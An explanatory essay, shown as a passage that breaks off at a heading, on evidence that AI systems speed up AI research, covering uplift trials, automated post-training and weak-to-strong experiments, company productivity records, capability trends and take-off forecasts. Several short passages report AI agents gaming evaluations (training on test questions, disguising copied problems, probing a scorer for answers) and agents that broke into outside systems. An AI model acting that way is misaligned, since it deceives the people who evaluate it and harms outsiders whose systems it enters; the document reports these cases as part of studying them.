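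## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Historical records mix many causes, and none covers a period when machines did much of the research. An experiment can isolate one part of the feedback loop by giving people or AI agents a fixed piece of work and measuring how far they get. Researchers have run many such tests since early 2025, but AI systems have improved so much in that time that the older results apply to tools few people still use.

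### People working with AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about a fifth.

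Although the slowdown has since ended, the programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff estimates of their own speed-up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The uncertainty intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

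METR considers even these figures unreliable. More programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 21.5%, but if programmers submit only the first 70 tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR thinks AI was probably helping more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

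METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants AI and the same task, and varied only the model. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, so the keenest users had no reason to stay away. But the figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

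### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

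The human comparison stops at eight hours, but with more time people can also achieve very large speed-ups on code that starts out slow. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count 77 records since May 2024, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold speed-up.

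Experts have already spent years working on the training code at leading companies. When AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and selects variations of programs, worked on an important part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models, it made that part 23% faster. This could be worth a lot of money to Google, but it is far less than a 52-fold speedup. METR (2026) has a similar worry about AI research benchmarks in general, which is that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. Most of these benchmarks also have no human score for comparison, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

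Anthropic's test is also small. According to the AI company Prime Intellect, it uses ordinary processors instead of the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. Prime Intellect's own experiment was much bigger. In it, 18 models made 153 unattended runs on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, each using eight H200 chips and lasting up to eight days. Even so, the company has no strong conviction that methods from such a contest would carry over to real training.

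### Training another model

A base model has learned to predict text but is bad at following instructions. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, with worked examples, feedback and other methods. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one H100 chip to post-train a base model by themselves.

Each run pairs one of four small base models with one of seven tests on subjects such as mathematics, programming, calling software tools, medical advice and creative writing. The agent starts without data or training code. It can search the web and choose any method, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

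In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete short Python programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's fees came to $4.62.

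Across all 28 pairings, the base models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, but the developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain probably came from better formatting rather than new ability, because base models often get an answer right but give it in the wrong format. When Rank's group put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%, which is about two-thirds of the best agent's gain.

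Agents beat the professionals in three cases. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B's score on a test of calling software tools to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's engineers had far more computing power, but they were building a general-purpose model, while the agent could optimize for one test at the expense of everything else.

Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to check for violations, and gave any run it flagged the score of the untrained model. In one large batch of runs, it raised 23 flags against five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of them in 84 runs, and once renamed functions in copied test problems to make them look original. Codex Max often trained on the questions of the tool-calling test, perhaps by mistake, because the public dataset labels them as training data. It beat Google on this same test,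 so its 89% score is reliable only if the checking model caught the runs that trained on the test questions.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, whose official version scored 44.8%. The agent closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and the official version, while the best agent in March had closed a little over a third, averaged over all four models. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, and thought going further would take more advanced methods. Progress is uneven across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at calling tools, 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% in creative writing, against 49.2%.

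### Nine agents on an open problem

Almost all the agents in PostTrainBench relied on standard recipes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, a problem with no good recipe. The problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves.

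The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is how often the same student is right if it learns from correct answers. The score is 0.5 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%.

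Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. They reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favor. Two people who work eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning old methods rather than looking for new ones, and the agents started with the people's code. More importantly, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

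The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to a single question and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as low as about ten. In a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the team disqualified such entries.

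Testing the methods on problems the agents never saw is a better check. The agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where it did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The method wasn't the agents' best, having scored 0.78 in the original test. Wen and colleagues suspect that the weak result came from their simple way of measuring the model's preferences. An intelligence explosion would need discoveries that work on large models, and the study contains no example of one, though a single trial can't show that such discoveries fail there.

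The agents did best when each started from a different, vaguely worded direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, as copies of one model tend to, and reached just under three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer test an idea with little compute before committing to full training.

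Anthropic suggests that a huge number of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This seems plausible when a reliable score shows within hours which ideas work, but much less plausible when a single experiment takes weeks or when researchers disagree about what counts as success.

### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, a system that Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, has more freedom than these agents. It comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, and report that one of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Lu's team had submitted three with the organisers' agreement, and withdrew the successful one before publication.

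Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, but rarely learn whether its result helps anyone build a better model. The AI Scientist therefore shows that an AI system can carry out a small project from start to finish, but provides little evidence about the value of the projects it chooses. Even newer systems fail at some much more routine work. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

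### Low apples and high apples

Agents often improve quickly at first and then get stuck. In PostTrainBench, they reached an average of 10–12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five. Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing research to picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

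Let $h$ be the share of apples within the agents' reach. $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

$$h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second represents the high ones, which only people can pick. In the invented example below, agents can reach 60% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as a person for the same money. A person finds about a tenth of the remaining apples each week.

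| Budget, in weeks of one person's pay | Share people pick working alone | Share agents pick working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 38% |
| 4 | 33% | 59% |
| 9 | 59% | 60% |
| 20 | 86% | 60% |

On this tree, the agents are worth about nine weeks of a person's work, no matter how long they run. Cunningham and Shetty therefore say that one agent can match one person, but two agents don't match two people. This limit is much stricter than the one duplicated effort imposes in the standard equation, where adding researchers always helps at least a little.

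The best plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people once they can pick the next apple more cheaply. In the example, the switch comes after 2.6 weeks' worth of spending, when 56% of the apples are gone. A person would have needed about eight weeks to pick that many, so the agents save about five and a half weeks, but only once. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before, until a better model can reach higher branches.

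Cunningham and Shetty's examples mostly fit this picture. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking, and many of them only adjusted constants. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two of the AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the time, while Muon, a new training method that people invented, saved 21%.

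In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely from such cases that an agent could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week, though elsewhere in the same article they say about a month. Five months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is very difficult. This is consistent with the model, in which each generation of AI can make more difficult advances, but the evidence that agents find only shallow improvements quickly became outdated.

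The model also leaves out some reasons why progress might not flatten. Human discoveries can bring new improvements within the agents' reach, and AI also helps people find improvements faster. If companies release better models every few months, the separate jumps could merge into smooth, rapid progress.

### Better scores and better successors

Most of these experiments measure how well AI systems do tasks that someone else has chosen and can score. The systems now have considerable skill at such tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities public models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But choosing the task can be the hard part of research. Anthropic picked the weak-to-strong problem because its single, objective score made it unusually suitable for automation,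 and says most AI safety problems are much less tidy.

Outsiders are also unlikely to learn whether success on small models carries over to the largest ones, because only a few companies can afford such tests and they treat the results as trade secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

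An intelligence explosion would also require the gains to compound. In PostTrainBench and the weak-to-strong study, a powerful agent improves a model with at most four billion parameters, which then does no research of its own. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) comes a little closer to a closed loop. It describes a system that generates post-training tasks for agents to attempt, so that records of the attempts can be used to train a model to do post-training, and thus to improve models itself.

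Cunningham and Shetty write that gains sustain themselves only if each doubling of an agent's time horizon, as defined by METR, makes it good enough at research to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. The number of doublings that each one causes is analogous to Yudkowsky's $k$ for chain reactions. Measuring it directly would require letting an agent improve the model it runs on, having the improved version do the next round, and repeating this for several generations without human help.

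## Company records and trends in AI capability

AI companies already run something like that experiment in their ordinary work, because each generation of models helps to build the next. But they hire people, buy chips and change their methods at the same time, so researchers can't use company records to isolate the models' contribution as they could in a controlled test. The records are still useful because they cover real research on the largest models, which few outsiders can study.

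### Code and judgement at Anthropic

AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its programming agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was above 80%, according to Anthropic. The amount of code each engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.

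Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years, but the company didn't save four years of labour, because without AI it would probably have left most of those errors alone.

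In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. There is good reason for that caution, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

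Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 was judged better than the person 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

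Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments, though the Claude model judging the answers may favour those of newer Claude models.

Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure that is closer to a measure of automation. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If people then moved to the other 74%, without help from AI, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

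### From faster coding to faster research

The same arithmetic explains why a huge speed-up in coding may be a small speed-up in research. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them, or 40%, writing code. The other 24 go on choosing experiments, waiting for them, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes 1.6 hours, and the week's work takes 25.6 hours instead of 40:

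$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/10} \approx 1.6$$

The researcher therefore gets about 1.6 times as much work done. Another tenfold improvement in coding would raise this to only 1.66 times, because coding now takes up just 6% of their time.

But the researcher in this example writes only 1.6 times as much code per week, while Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much. The engineers must have moved towards code-heavy work, or the new lines must be worth less than the old ones. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply if the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones. Under all the standard economic models he tried, each researcher's effective output would have more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's own warning about quality suggests the assumption is generous.

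Extra work of low value causes a similar problem in surveys. In a METR survey, the median respondents reported that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) suggests that people may do extra tasks that suit AI but weren't worth doing before. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but may have needed only two charts.

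Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor either, since they still need chips for their experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, estimating that about a fivefold gain would be enough and interpreting the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about an eightfold gain. The table shows how much this disagreement matters if the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of labour, as in the standard equation.

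| Speed-up of labour that would double progress | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

The last column uses the answer Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was about double their answer a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster.

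### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Until June 2026, all the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, and one researcher in ten used $23,000 or more, according to the report's November update.

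These figures measure effort, and an agent that runs all night may achieve nothing. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

OpenAI asked research staff a hypothetical question about how much of their team they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that 60% of a team with agents would produce as much as the full team without them. Agents would then make each person about 1.7 times as productive, a rough estimate that is close to the figure in the coding example and far below the claims in Anthropic's polls.

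The agents succeeded without help at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

The main ideas also still came mostly from people. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the post-training and safety staff for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with all the core ideas. Some of the main training staff said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another researcher believed he was still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

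### Longer tasks, and too few of them

The best-known record from outside the companies is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record (about 3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold). In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (about 10-fold growth a year).

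A steady exponential would keep the same doubling time, so the trend seems to have accelerated. It is harder to say whether the acceleration is continuous. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Even if such a curve did fit, the infinity might result from the choice of measure, as Ord warns that some do.

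The newer estimates also depend on how many hard tasks the test contains. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its early-2026 task set. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress, enough to make a steady trend look like a jump or to hide a real jump. METR has since added harder tasks, and on those with checkable answers the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

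Models have reached nearly full marks on other tests. Their scores rose from low single digits in two years on SWE-bench, where they have to fix real software bugs, and from about 20% in 15 months on CORE-Bench, where they have to reproduce published research. Once scores are this high, they level off whether or not the models keep improving.

Real research tasks are messier than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares AI's performance on both by the length of task it completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard. For real research tasks, he puts that length at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Benchmark trends would suggest tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure has grown far more slowly than those trends predict.

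OpenAI's success rates suggest that both sides are partly right. The first two rows of the table show OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents completed without help. The other two are rough estimates based on the assumption that success falls with task length along the type of curve METR uses.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
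| Length of task completed half the time | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The length of task that the agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with almost fourfold at METR's pace, while the length they complete 80% of the time barely changed. So the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The bottom row extrapolates a long way from two points, though its result matches Naam's figure. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could make the numbers too high or too low.

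Familiarity with the work explains part of the gap between 27 hours and 2.2 hours. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions estimates that someone who knows it well could be up to ten times as fast. The rest of the gap at 80% probably comes from unclear instructions, broken tools and goals that no program can score. How much this slows research depends on how much time each failure wastes. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if somebody can check its work in five minutes.

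### A line that changes slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its points have no natural meaning, but Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which by that rule would double the horizon every 4.3 months. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in task length, and an upward bend means the doublings are getting closer together.

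Epoch AI found that the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. To see what kind of change this was, Epoch AI fitted various curves to four measures of capability. Three of the measures showed an acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

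AI can't have caused much of that bend by improving itself, because in 2024 it was still writing very little of the companies' code. A new way of training models is a more likely cause. Several other curves also fitted the data almost as well as the two lines.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set after its release in September. Gaining five points usually takes about four months, so the record came two or three months early, far less than the ten years AI Impacts required to call an advance a jump. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later. Epoch AI tried both models and four others on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

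According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which probably contains more programming and agent tasks and less advanced mathematics. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line for the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that the size of the apparent acceleration depends on where one breaks the line. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

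The larger figure depends almost entirely on one model, which came out two months after the previous one. Estimates based on more models have stayed near the smaller figure.

### An outside look at the acceleration

METR produced the most thorough of those estimates after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement is also that the pace of progress has doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

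METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. It also says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

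There are other explanations. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than extending a lead. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so its record is a useful comparison. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's long-run trend of 14 points a year. If heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's models should have improved faster than that. The comparison is loose, because the two companies use different versions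 of the index and OpenAI paused some of its training last summer after its agents broke into outside systems. Even so, it makes me doubt that AI explains as much as 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

### The figures that are missing

A company's pace of AI progress could double once without leading to an intelligence explosion. Suppose two companies each double their pace while tripling their stock of chips, then stop buying chips and hiring people. At the first company, progress falls back to its old rate. At the second, it keeps getting faster because each model speeds up work on the next by more than rising difficulty slows it down. Only the second has self-sustaining acceleration, but an index of capability would have looked the same for both until the buying and hiring stopped.

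Telling them apart requires data on both the inputs to research and the resulting progress. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Combined with yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, these figures would give much better estimates of $r$, the returns to research effort, than counts of published papers do. They also ask for the share of research contributions that AI produces, and for evidence on whether chips, data, slow training runs or tasks that still need people are holding up the rest. In September 2026 they judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

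In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper, two METR researchers and seven other economists break the feedback into separate links and estimate the strength of each. They call their estimates very loose and list facts that the companies could release to improve them.

In Benjamin Jones's model, how researchers spend their working hours would be as informative as the machines' share of the budget. If they now spend nearly all day choosing and interpreting experiments, those tasks have become the bottleneck.

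METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, and found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic's redactions also covered this analysis. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

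## Forecasts of take-off speed and surveys of experts

Company records show how fast AI has been improving, but a forecast of take-off also needs numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how much each gain in ability speeds up the next. Forecasters have filled the gaps with economic models, surveys and guesses. Since 2023 their best-known estimates have moved by years in both directions.

### Davidson's model of computing power

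Davidson built his 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. It extends "Bio Anchors", a 2020 forecast in which Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains the main steps:

1. He guesses how much computing power it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, using the algorithms of 2020. His median is $10^{36}$ operations.
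2. He guesses how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20% of the tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times less "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
3. He uses the standard equation for research to work out how fast chips and algorithms improve, and assumes that investors spend more as AI becomes more useful.
4. As AI moves from 20% to 100% of tasks, it takes over more of the research on chips and software, which speeds up both.

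He then runs the model many times with different values. He expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during the transition, and possibly a hundredfold. AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 5.7 years at the fivefold rate and in two years at the hundredfold rate.

The size of the gap matters just as much and is very uncertain. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's range runs from tenfold to a billionfold. At fivefold growth a year, closing the gap would take between 17 months and 13 years. As evidence for a small gap, Davidson points out that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which corresponds to about ten times as much training. As evidence for a large one, he notes that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might do a fifth of human work long before it can do the rest.

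The table gives his probabilities, which he called "not robust". The last column shows what happens if full automation needs only about $10^{31}$ operations.

| Length of take-off | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | | |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

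The take-off in the middle column is slower because Davidson expects companies to automate AI research before most other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of AI research and make that research 1.8 times as fast. A measurement that starts when AI can do 20% of AI research therefore includes an earlier period, when AI helps its developers less.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried the online version of the model and found it hard to choose settings that produced no intelligence explosion. One way was to set λ very low, which means assuming that extra researchers achieve almost nothing when they work at the same time. The forecast of a fast take-off therefore depends on the assumption that millions of AI researchers can collaborate at least moderately well.

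Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. Its original settings put full automation around 2040, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but algorithms improved by 200% a year, not the 30% they forecast. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a fourfold one.

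Epoch AI's GATE model is similar but connects AI development to a model of the world economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on chips. With its median settings, full automation arrives in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Epoch AI nor Davidson claims to have a good model of what happens after AI research is fully automated.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) focused on that later period. They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that computing power for training would then stop growing. For each later milestone, they guessed how long people would take to reach it without AI and how many times faster AI would make the work.

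| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Years people would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4, or none (15% chance) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

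The right-hand column adds up to 118 years, which the forecast compresses into about one. If people would need $T$ years for a step, and the speed-up rises by a steady percentage from $m_1$ to $m_2$ as the work gets done, the step takes

$$\frac{T}{m_1} \times \frac{1 - m_1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

years. The 19 years between the two kinds of AI researcher then shrink to less than four months. All three steps take about ten months, slightly less than in the published forecast, partly because medians of lopsided distributions don't simply add up.

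The speed-ups make some allowance for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but AI research as a whole only five times as fast. The 25-fold figure relies mostly on AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions.

The last step is the least certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long people would need to complete it is 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times human speed, a million years of work would take five centuries. The median of 95 years is therefore little more than a sign that they considered the step very hard. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

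Other forecasters considered it fast but possible. Forethought published a model by Davidson and Tom Houlden that also starts when AI can do all AI research and holds computing power constant. It gives a 60% chance that AI then makes at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years. Forethought also estimated a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

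In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case. On the forum post *Comments on AI 2027*, critics called the scenario's title odd because the forecasters' medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. One of the forecasters defended the title, saying that 2027 was the most likely year and that the 2033 figure came from outside forecasters.

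### A slower model, then a much earlier date

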